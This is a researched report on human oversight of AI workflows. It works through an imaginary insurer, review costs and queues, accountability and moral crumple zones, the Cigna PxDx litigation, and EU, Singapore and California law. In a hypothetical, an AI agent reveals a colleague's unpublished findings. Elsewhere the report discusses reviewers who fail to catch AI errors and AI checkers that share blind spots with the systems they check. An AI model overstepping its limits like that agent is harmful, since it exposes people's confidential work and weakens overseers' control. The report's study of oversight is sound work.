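# Human Oversight of AI Workflows: Accountability, Review Costs and the Preservation of Expertise

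## What it means to oversee an AI workflow

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch an AI system, judge what it produces and step in when something is wrong. Organisations rely on it when AI does part of a job but they remain accountable for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and fit that person into the organisation. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the presence of a person in the process is very little evidence that oversight is effective.

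An imaginary insurer receives 10,000 claims a day. An AI system reads each claim, compares it with the policy and drafts a decision to pay, pay in part, refuse or ask for more documents. The letter to the customer carries the insurer's name. This is an AI workflow, a repeated series of steps in which AI does some of the work and an organisation takes responsibility for the output. A reviewer is an employee who checks the drafts and can approve, change or reject them.

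The AI error rate, p, is the share of drafts that are wrong. If p is 2%, the insurer has 200 wrong drafts a day. It doesn't know which ones, but it can use routing, a rule or score that decides which claims go to a person and which go straight out. Suppose routing sends 1,000 claims to reviewers, 120 of the 200 wrong drafts are among them, and the reviewers spot 90. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they detect among those they review, is 75%. Even with this good catch rate, 110 wrong decisions still reach customers, because reviewers missed 30 and nobody looked at the other 80.

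For some claims, the AI can't provide a usable draft, perhaps because the system is down or the claim is a kind it can't handle. The AI failure probability, π, is the chance of this happening on any one claim. It differs from p because the insurer knows in these cases that it has no usable draft. A person must then settle the claim from scratch, and their fallback skill is how well they do this without AI.

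### Where a person can act

Staff can intervene in this workflow at several points. Before any claim arrives, managers can set rules, for example that the AI may pay small claims but may never refuse a life-insurance claim on its own. While claims are being processed, reviewers can approve drafts one by one or handle only the exceptions the system sends them. Afterwards, auditors can rework a sample of closed claims. Somebody can also have the authority to stop the whole workflow.

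These do different jobs. A rule applies to every claim at almost no cost per claim, but it catches only the problems its author foresaw. Approval happens before the insurer pays, so it can prevent a mistake. An audit happens afterwards and can only help to repair one, but it may reveal patterns that no single file would show, such as regular slight underpayment for water damage. The usefulness of a stop button depends largely on the fallback, because an insurer that switches off its AI still has 10,000 claims to settle that day.

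Gaube and colleagues similarly arrange oversight in layers. In real time, a person corrects or halts individual outputs. At the systemic level, developers monitor aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers enforce the law and the organisation's contracts. People in different layers have to communicate. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same odd refusal can fix each letter, but the cause will remain unless they report the pattern to the developers.

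Oversight also depends on what exactly the person is approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. "This claim is probably fraudulent" is a prediction, "refuse it" is a recommendation, refusing the claim is a decision, and sending the letter is execution. A person can intervene between any two of these steps, but has no chance to do so if the software sends the letter as soon as it is drafted.

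Gaube and colleagues hold that people need enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so, wherever the insurer places them in the workflow. Without these, review is nominal, meaning that the person who signs off lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result.

### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners often describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in a case and acts on it.

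A person *in the loop* approves each claim before it becomes final. The insurer can then identify who made each decision, and the reviewer has a chance to stop every error. But review delays decisions, and the labour required grows in step with volume (at six minutes a file, 10,000 claims a day take 1,000 working hours). Reviewers may also become less attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Users face repeated requests for permission and stop looking closely at what they approve.

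"Human in the loop" often has a broad meaning. Mitchell and colleagues use it for any design in which people actively give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace it to three traditions. The human's role was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise grave actions in debates on autonomous weapons, and to supply corrections that train the model in machine learning. Two managers who promise a human in the loop may therefore mean different things.

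A person *on the loop* watches and steps in on exceptions, while the system settles everything else by default. This lets the insurer save its review capacity, the number of cases its qualified people can examine properly in a given time, for the claims that seem to need it. But a wrong draft that looks ordinary goes out without review, so the arrangement works only as well as the routing or alarm that calls the person in.

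Someone *over the loop* sets the rules and judges aggregate results. This takes far less staff time than the other arrangements, since a manager can read the same monthly figures whether the insurer handles 10,000 claims a day or 100,000. It also works well for spotting patterns. But nobody reviews an individual claim before the insurer refuses it. If the customer asks why, the insurer can cite its policy and average results, but must reconstruct how it reached that particular decision.

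An organisation can use different forms of oversight for different decisions. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* uses a matrix of ambiguity and risk to divide decisions between people and AI. By that logic, the insurer might stay over the loop for cracked windscreens and in the loop for disputed disability claims.

### Three requirements that conflict

Whatever the arrangement, an identified person or organisation must be accountable for the result, which means explaining the decision and bearing its consequences. If the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a burned-down house, the customer needs someone who can give the reasons and correct the mistake. Saying that the model scored the claim low does neither. Deciding who should be accountable is harder than it sounds. Hodge (2026), in *Don’t overestimate the value of 'human in the loop' for AI governance*,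 asks which human an organisation should give the job to, and whether it should be only one person. Adding people can make the problem worse. In an example from hiring, Gaube and colleagues found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would be clearly responsible.

The work of checking also has to stay manageable as volume grows. The insurer can double its output of drafts by buying more computing, but it can't double its experienced claims staff that way. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* summarises research on this gap. The researchers expect firms to differ more in their ability to stand behind what AI produces than in their ability to deploy it, and, in MIT Sloan's account, they point to a "scarce capacity" for human verification. A draft saves no labour if checking it takes as long as settling the claim by hand.

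Finally, the people who check the work must keep their domain expertise, the knowledge and practised judgement needed to do the work in a field and to recognise bad work. A claims handler who has settled hundreds of burst-pipe cases will notice that a repair estimate leaves out the subfloor. *Human by Design* (2026), a report by the British standards body BSI, argues that automating tasks can raise output, but that people develop judgement by doing the work themselves with a mentor's guidance. A useful measure is the engagement share, h, the share of the work that people actively do or work through. If staff work through 500 of the 10,000 claims and leave the rest to the AI, h is 5%. A low h risks deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, and never-skilling, in which newcomers never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research pointing to both.

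Each of these is reasonable on its own, but the obvious way to meet one tends to undermine another. Having a person approve every case makes someone answerable for each decision, but it is expensive. The insurer can save money by automating most cases, but its staff then lose the practice that builds expertise, and after some years it may have nobody left who can handle the cases it kept for people. Accountability then suffers too, because a reviewer who can't tell a good refusal from a bad one can't honestly explain either. The insurer could have staff settle some claims by hand to stay in practice, but on any given day that looks like paying people to do what the AI would have done for almost nothing.

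Many specialists seem to share the concern about expertise. In May 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of experts whether responsible AI (RAI) efforts fail without cultivating human expertise for verification, and 84% agreed, according to Career Ahead Online's *Beyond Verification*. The careers site calls this a study, which makes it sound bigger than it probably was. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* distinguishes the programme's global surveys of executives from its "smaller, curated expert panels". An earlier round had 20 panellists, according to the journal's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue*. In a group of that size, the 16% who didn't agree would be about three people. The figure therefore measures the opinions of some invited experts, not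 how often AI projects fail because they lack expertise.

The main reservation that Career Ahead Online reports comes from Öykü Işık, who argued that AI's core value lies in speed and scale, and that relying too heavily on human judgement could create bottlenecks. The proposed compromise is to automate routine work and leave edge cases and high-stakes decisions to experts. This addresses the bottlenecks, but it doesn't explain how the next generation will gain expertise if experts used to learn on the routine claims.

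### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

This worry is much older than today's AI. Its classic statement is Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about industrial plants whose operators had moved from running the process by hand to monitoring the computer that ran it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

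The argument begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they couldn't work out how to automate. Typically, the operator must still monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

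Taking over from an automated process requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has been monitoring such a process "may now be an inexperienced one". People usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average. People also retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by using it and getting feedback, so classroom instruction without practice is not enough. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day, whose monitors were former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills, a problem now called never-skilling.

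Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Better attention also wouldn't solve the more basic problem that the organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if human judgement wasn't adequate for the decisions, it is hard to see on what basis the human should accept or reject them.

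The argument about knowledge applies almost entirely to the insurer. The half-hour limit and the points about manual dexterity apply loosely at best, because a reviewer with a claim file isn't watching a dial that rarely moves and doesn't have to bring a pressurised vessel under control within seconds. The argument about knowledge even casts doubt on putting a person in the loop to preserve expertise, because Bainbridge thought that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". A reviewer who approves ready-made drafts all day may be in much the same position. Mitchell and colleagues take the argument furthest, claiming that with AI agents "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of the system weakens the critical thinking and skills needed to supervise it. They make this claim in a position paper and describe some of the evidence as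 early.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that suggestion was "laughable". Another common proposal was to give bored monitors more to detect. The insurer could do this by inserting planted-error tasks, which are claims with a known mistake, to test or reward checking. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often because operators would stop trusting it, but an insurer might avoid that by telling its reviewers about the planted mistakes.

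All of these remedies cost money, and they are harder to justify when the automation works well. Operators get plenty of experience in their normal work if alarms are frequent, but if alarms are rare, someone has to pay for the practice. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training their operators.

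## Accountability: what it takes to answer for an AI-assisted decision

An organisation can give someone a monitoring job that nobody could do well, as Bainbridge described, and still hold that person accountable when a mistake gets through. Whether this is fair depends on what "accountable" means. People use the word in four senses, and a different person can be accountable for the same mistake in each.

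Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a house that burned down. An AI drafted the refusal, a reviewer approved it, a manager set the reviewer's daily quota and a vendor supplied the model. All of them helped cause the refusal, but that isn't enough for moral responsibility, which makes it appropriate to blame someone. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions that philosophers usually require: the person's actions contributed to the harm, and the person understood the situation well enough. The AI meets the first condition, but on most philosophical accounts software isn't an appropriate target of blame. The reviewer may not have understood the situation well enough to meet the second.

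*Legal liability* is a duty to pay or otherwise put things right, which the law often assigns regardless of fault. For example, an insurer owes a homeowner money for a fire the policy covers, even if none of its employees did anything wrong. *Answerability inside the organisation* is the duty to explain the decision to a manager, auditor or anyone else entitled to ask, and to accept the consequences. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models. They argue that liability without accountability amounts to punishment without proof, and they criticise writers for often treating accountability as interchangeable with liability or explainability.

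A person can owe an explanation without being at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this "strict moral answerability". They imagine a research-group lead whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each one without defeating the purpose of the agent, so she sets its rules beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. If the agent reveals a colleague's unpublished findings, she owes the colleague an explanation even if her rules were sensible, because she had the chance to take precautions. By the same reasoning, the manager who sets the rules and quotas at an insurer often has more to answer for than the reviewer, who had fewer chances to prevent the mistake.

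### When a reviewer can fairly answer for a decision

A reviewer can fairly answer for an AI-assisted decision only if they have the authority, information, competence and time to review it. If any of these is missing, the review is nominal. An organisation can easily claim to provide all four. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that even researchers often invoke oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they use and what power they have to overrule.

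If a reviewer at the insurer approves 300 proposals in a seven-hour day without breaks, they have an average of 84 seconds for each.

This reviewer probably has formal authority to reject drafts, because the screen has a reject button. But suppose that 2% of drafts are wrong and that rejecting one means spending ten minutes settling the claim by hand. A perfect reviewer would spend an hour on the six bad drafts and have about 73 seconds for each of the other 294. If the manager only counts closed files, every rejection makes the reviewer look slow, which is a good reason not to reject drafts.

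To have enough information, the reviewer needs the underlying file, because an AI summary that leaves out a witness statement looks just as tidy as a complete one. In eighty-four seconds, a reviewer can open a loss adjuster's report but probably can't read twenty pages of it.

The quota doesn't measure competence. A reviewer with fifteen years of experience in fire claims may notice in a minute an error that a newcomer would miss in an hour. The insurer should be able to show which kinds of claims a reviewer has settled and how many planted errors they catch, rather than just assume that the reviewer is competent.

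Time is the most obvious problem, although the average alone doesn't prove that the review is nominal. If 240 of the proposals are cracked windscreens that take 40 seconds each, the reviewer has more than four minutes for each of the other 60. If all 300 are disputed claims that need six minutes each, the reviewer can examine 70 properly and has no time left for the other 230. Reviewers also tend to check less as errors become rarer, so they may not use the time even when they have plenty.

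For the disputed claims, whoever set the quota should answer for most of the mistakes. The reviewer can fairly answer for smaller failures, such as ignoring a clear warning on the screen. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people in high-stakes roles justify decisions in their own words. This would be better evidence of thought than a click, but if our reviewer spent thirty seconds typing, only 54 seconds would be left to think.

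### Moral crumple zones and false assurance

In practice, people don't reliably blame whoever set the quota. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

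One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recover from a stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly and with unreliable readings. They also had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, because the automation normally did it. Case studies like this show how blame can settle on the wrong person, or on too few people, but not how often this happens.

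In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. The policies may also do harm by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool, point to the official who signs off on its output, and leave that official to take the blame. Green argues that before adopting a tool, agencies should justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review.

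*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists roles for a person besides catching errors, such as protecting people's dignity and taking responsibility for the decision. The homeowner wants a named person who can listen to the complaint that the investigator visited the wrong address, look at the file and reverse the refusal. This is also easier than monitoring, because a reviewer who would never have found the wrong address among 300 drafts may have no trouble confirming it once the homeowner has pointed it out.

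This reply seems partly right, but it is a much stronger argument for a well-staffed appeals desk than for a sign-off that takes 84 seconds. The person hearing the appeal needs authority, information, competence and time, whether or not they approved the original draft. Appeals also help only those who complain, and a customer who doesn't realise that the insurer underpaid them won't ask who was responsible.

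### Cigna's bulk denials

One dispute over nominal review involves Cigna, among the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, saying in a letter signed by one of its medical directors that the test wasn't medically necessary. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal records that this doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

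In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. The monthly volume provides a rough check. A doctor who did nothing but deny claims for 21 seven-hour days would have just under nine seconds for each of 60,000 claims. So if the count is right, the time per case could be several times the reported average and still be only about a tenth of our reviewer's 84 seconds.

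Cigna's stronger argument is that the task didn't need much time. By its account, PxDx identified claims whose diagnosis codes didn't meet its coverage policies, and medical directors looked at the codes, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial. On this view, most of the medical judgement went into writing the policy, and applying it to a claim is fairly mechanical. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reported that Cigna also maintains that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", that it runs only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because the question of what a doctor's signature means is the same either way.

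Cigna's account would be a reasonable defence of oversight over the loop, but the plaintiffs say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered this in March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Hilton and Courthouse News both reported that he rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

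Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty, meaning a failure to run the plan in its members' interests, and for violations of California's unfair-competition law. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

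Three of the six plaintiffs also lost the right to challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters were on file for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. People can't contest a nominal review, at Cigna or elsewhere, if they don't know or can't prove which process produced the refusal.

The case has not yet gone to trial. In August 2026 the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which asked for about two more weeks to gather evidence. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would request class-action status on 29 October 2026, and written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.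 The California plaintiffs are suing the company rather than the doctor who signed the vitamin D letter, although the news coverage named the doctor.

### What a lack of choice does to the overseer

People who have nothing real to decide may stop feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

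Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. The difference across the four groups was large (H = 98.87, p < .001, where H is a rank-test statistic that grows as the groups diverge). The one-action group also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had known less. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two-action and six-action groups, so a small amount of real choice seems to have been enough for people to feel responsible.

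The one-action group also made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine videos. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two produced no significant improvement, so the decision support helped only when it left people no choice. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in that case.

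Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups. The abstract says the same of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six (H = 11.35, p < .01).

The participants were online recruits who presumably had little experience with drones, and no real drone was at risk. They also rated themselves, so the experiment can't show whom a customer, employer or judge would blame. Outsiders might well blame the person with one option as much as the person with six, which would put the overseer in the position Elish describes. Participants in every group could reject all the actions but did so less than 2% of the time. The researchers think this was probably because rejection couldn't save the drone. The insurer's reject button could be just as useless if pressing it doesn't lead to a proper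 second look.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of those considered here. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or set health insurance prices. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum review time per case, though a regulator could perhaps treat time as part of "support".

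For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not ordinary claims for house fires.

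The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to such claims. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The organisation that controls the data is responsible for meeting these requirements.

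Article 22 sets no standard of competence, but guidelines adopted by European data-protection authorities in 2018 do. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. An insurer whose reviewers approve everything in a few seconds may therefore legally be making solely automated decisions, even if its documented process includes human review. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in the SCHUFA case (2023), holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

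The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, proposed AI risk-management guidelines in November 2025 that would make the board and senior management accountable for how a bank or insurer governs its AI. The institution would need controls that include human oversight, and enough capable staff to operate them, but the proposal doesn't prescribe a professional qualification for reviewers. Under MAS's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, firms are accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build, and should give customers a way to appeal. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but it can affect how MAS rates an institution's risk.

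California is much more specific about competence for one kind of decision, the denial or modification of a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Under section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may make that decision. The health plan is responsible for compliance. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this section, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted. Since January 2025 another California law, SB 1120, has explicitly barred AI tools from making such denials. Section 1367.01(e) sets strict limits on who may decide but is much less clear about how closely that person must review a request, which is the point on which Cigna and its members disagree.

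### Paying for failures as a substitute for review

Clients could instead care less about who checked the work and ask the provider to promise to pay if it fails. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, argues that such a promise may also reveal whether a provider's staff could still do the work without AI. This is hard to see from the work itself, because an excellent AI-produced structural calculation doesn't show whether the engineer who signed it would have noticed a mistake. Bauer cites Galdin and Silbert's (2025) study of an online labour market as evidence that polished text has already lost much of its value as a signal. After large language models arrived, the coefficient linking a worker's written application to the chance of being considered fell from 0.0967 to 0.0340.

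In Bauer's model, a promise to pay is cheaper for a provider with better fallback skill. The expected cost per case is

θ × π × (1 − ρ) × Λ

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, ρ is the chance that staff rescue a case after the AI fails, θ is the chance that the client can prove an unrescued failure, and Λ is what the provider then actually has to pay. Suppose π is 10%, θ is 50% and the provider promises €10,000 for a proven failure. A firm whose staff rescue 90% of AI failures expects to pay €50 per case, and one whose staff rescue 40% expects to pay €300. Doubling the promise raises the expected payment by €50 for the first firm and €300 for the second. The skilled firm can therefore promise a sum that the unskilled one wouldn't want to match, and a client who understands this can infer skill from the promise.

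Contract law limits how well this works. Since a client can't prove every failure, the payment must exceed the loss to cover the failures that go uncompensated. If a client can prove only half of the failures, a €5,000 loss requires a promised payment of €10,000. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce the extra amount if they regard it as a penalty. Bauer assumes that American courts allow no more than the loss and that English courts allow about three times the loss, with a defensible range of 1.2 to 4 times.

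Bauer then applies the model to five occupations in Britain and the United States. A large enough promise is feasible in only two of the ten combinations, British software development and British audit. In British legal research and radiology the law would allow the necessary sum, but the provider couldn't credibly pay it.

Clients also learn nothing from the promise if somebody else pays. Britain's National Health Service pools the cost of clinical negligence, so an individual provider's promise is weak evidence of its own skill. Even a generous promise is worthless if suing costs more than a client can expect to recover. Where firms can make promises too small to be worth enforcing, the least skilled firms do so, and clients can't tell them apart. The most skilled firms may all promise the most the law allows, so the promise helps clients distinguish only the firms in between.

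German law on standard contract terms in effect sets a minimum on the liability a firm can offer. If a firm caps its liability too low, courts strike out the whole cap and the firm faces unlimited liability. This can stop weak firms from using empty promises to hide their lack of skill. But it also raises the smallest promise a firm can make and can push more firms to the upper limit on what they can promise. Bauer therefore finds no general answer to whether a legal minimum makes skill easier to see.

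A provider that can't promise more can make its failures easier to prove, for example by keeping better logs and agreeing in advance what counts as acceptable work. That would also have helped identify which Cigna patients went through PxDx. But in the model, better proof also raises the level of skill at which firms start making meaningful promises, so it doesn't always reveal more.

All of this is theory, calibrated to published figures and to interpretations of the law. Bauer didn't estimate the model's effects from real contracts or test whether clients read liability terms this way. The paper discloses that Bauer founded and runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a practitioner book that draws on the work. The basic logic, that a promise to pay for failures is cheaper for people who can prevent them, is plausible without the calibration. The counts of where such a promise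 works depend heavily on the assumptions, and at the low end of the range for English law, even fewer British occupations would pass the penalty test.

Liability also does only part of what a reviewer is supposed to do. The homeowner can receive compensation without anyone explaining the refusal, and liability can reveal a provider's skill only if the provider has kept some. Bauer treats maintaining that skill as a separate investment, which requires people to work through a larger share of cases as AI failures become rarer.

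## The cost of human review as volume grows

An insurer that wants a person to examine every claim must pay for that person's time, whoever pays for the mistakes. Operational scalability describes how the cost and delay of oversight change as AI output grows. Oversight scales well if the insurer can handle twice as many claims while spending much less than twice as much on checking them, without making customers wait longer. It scales badly if spending must grow as fast as the number of claims, or if the insurer can avoid that only by letting unreviewed claims pile up.

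When a person must approve every claim, the number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of claims. An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a day, with six minutes of review for each, needs 1,000 hours of review a day, or 143 reviewers working seven hours each. At 20,000 claims it needs 286. If settling a claim by hand takes 30 minutes, the insurer would need 715 people to handle 10,000 claims without AI, so using AI greatly reduces the staff required. But the insurer can't reduce the 143 reviewers any further while each claim needs six minutes of review, even if the AI drafts become free.

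The 143 reviewers have 1,001 working hours a day between them, one more than they need. If volume rises to 10,500 claims a day and the insurer hires nobody, the backlog grows by 490 claims a day. After 20 working days, the backlog equals almost a full day's work for the team, and every new claim waits that long.

Waits also grow before the work exceeds capacity, because claims arrive unevenly. The textbook case is a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and handling times that vary at random. The average wait before review starts is then

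load / (1 − load) × handling time

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming work takes up. At 80% load the wait is four handling times, or 24 minutes for six-minute claims. At 95% it is 19 handling times, or nearly two hours. Less than a fifth more work has made the wait almost five times as long.

Waits are much shorter with a large team. If 143 interchangeable reviewers shared one queue at 95% load, the average wait would be under a minute, because somebody is nearly always about to finish a file. The formula therefore matters most for scarce specialists. If only one employee can judge whether a crack comes from subsidence, those claims must wait for that person no matter how many generalists the insurer employs.

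### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with those that are harder to automate further along. In the simpler version of the model, automating task i costs

c_A = i / K

where K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to AI. If K doubles, the cost halves. Firms automate a task when this cost falls below w, the wage they would otherwise pay.

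Verifying the same task costs

c_H = w × t / S

Here t is the time until anyone can tell whether the output was right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer may learn of a coding error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Catalini and colleagues treat the wait as a cost because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it until then. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts are also paid more, so verification becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. A firm verifies a task only if checking it costs less than B, the most the firm is willing to spend.

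Computing power (K) appears in the first formula but not the second. As K grows, AI becomes the cheaper way to do almost everything, but the share of work that people can afford to check still depends on wages, budgets, feedback and experience. Experience may even shrink if automation takes away the work juniors used to learn from.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task. AI can do six of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to verify five, including four of those six. Those four make up the *verifiable share*, 40%. The *measurability gap* is the share AI can do minus the share people can verify, or 60% − 50% = 10%. The gap understates the problem, because AI can cheaply do two kinds of task, or 20%, that nobody can afford to check. If more computing power then lets AI do nine kinds, including all five that people can verify, the gap and the uncheckable share both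 reach 40%.

Firms may release this work anyway, because they keep the savings and bear only part of the damage. Suppose the insurer pays reviewers €40 an hour, so that a six-minute review costs €4. If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of those, the insurer pays for about 67 reviews, or €267, to catch one error. If a wrong decision costs the insurer only €100 on average, because most customers never complain, it makes more money by not checking, even if the same mistake costs the customer €1,000 in damp and delayed repairs.

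Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks like good work until its faults emerge. In the model, this harm equals the amount of AI labour, times the share that nobody reliably verifies, times how far the AI has drifted from what people intended. Stricter liability would raise the budget B. If the insurer expected to pay more than €267 for each mistake, it would have a financial reason to review.

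### How much checking needs a person

Catalini and colleagues don't fit their theoretical model to data. Their conclusion that the gap will widen follows largely from leaving computing power out of the cost of verification. The obvious objection is that computers already do a great deal of checking, and more computing power makes it cheaper. A program can confirm for all 10,000 claims that the policy was in force and that the payment is within its limit. Software tests run code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A proof checker checks each step of a formal mathematical proof more reliably than a human referee could.

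Catalini and colleagues deal with this partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when code passes a test, they count it as execution and reserve "verification" for the checks that remain. That makes their premise harder to refute but also less informative, since its significance then depends on how many checks remain. Those checks aren't trivial, because somebody has to decide which answers the test should expect, and a proof checker can't establish whether the theorem is the one the client needed. The insurer's program can confirm that a payment is within the limit but not that the investigator visited the right house. In their model, firms can also use AI to check AI at a falling cost, but Catalini and colleagues expect the checking system to share blind spots with the one it checks.

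In software, many changes seem to need little human attention. Developers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before somebody merges it into the main program. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 pull requests by AI agents, of which 28.3% merged instantly. Using simple cues such as file types and the size of the change, a model could pick out a fifth of the pull requests that included 69% of the high-effort ones. This is good evidence that review effort is concentrated in a minority of cases. It is much weaker evidence about errors, because an instant merge shows only that nobody spent long on the change.

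Tools can reduce the insurer's review costs. If automatic checks cut reading time from six minutes to four per claim, 10,000 claims need 96 reviewers instead of 143. But doubling the volume still doubles the staff. To keep staff from growing in proportion to volume, the insurer has to release some claims without human review, and it then depends on routing to select those claims well.

### Review loads in software

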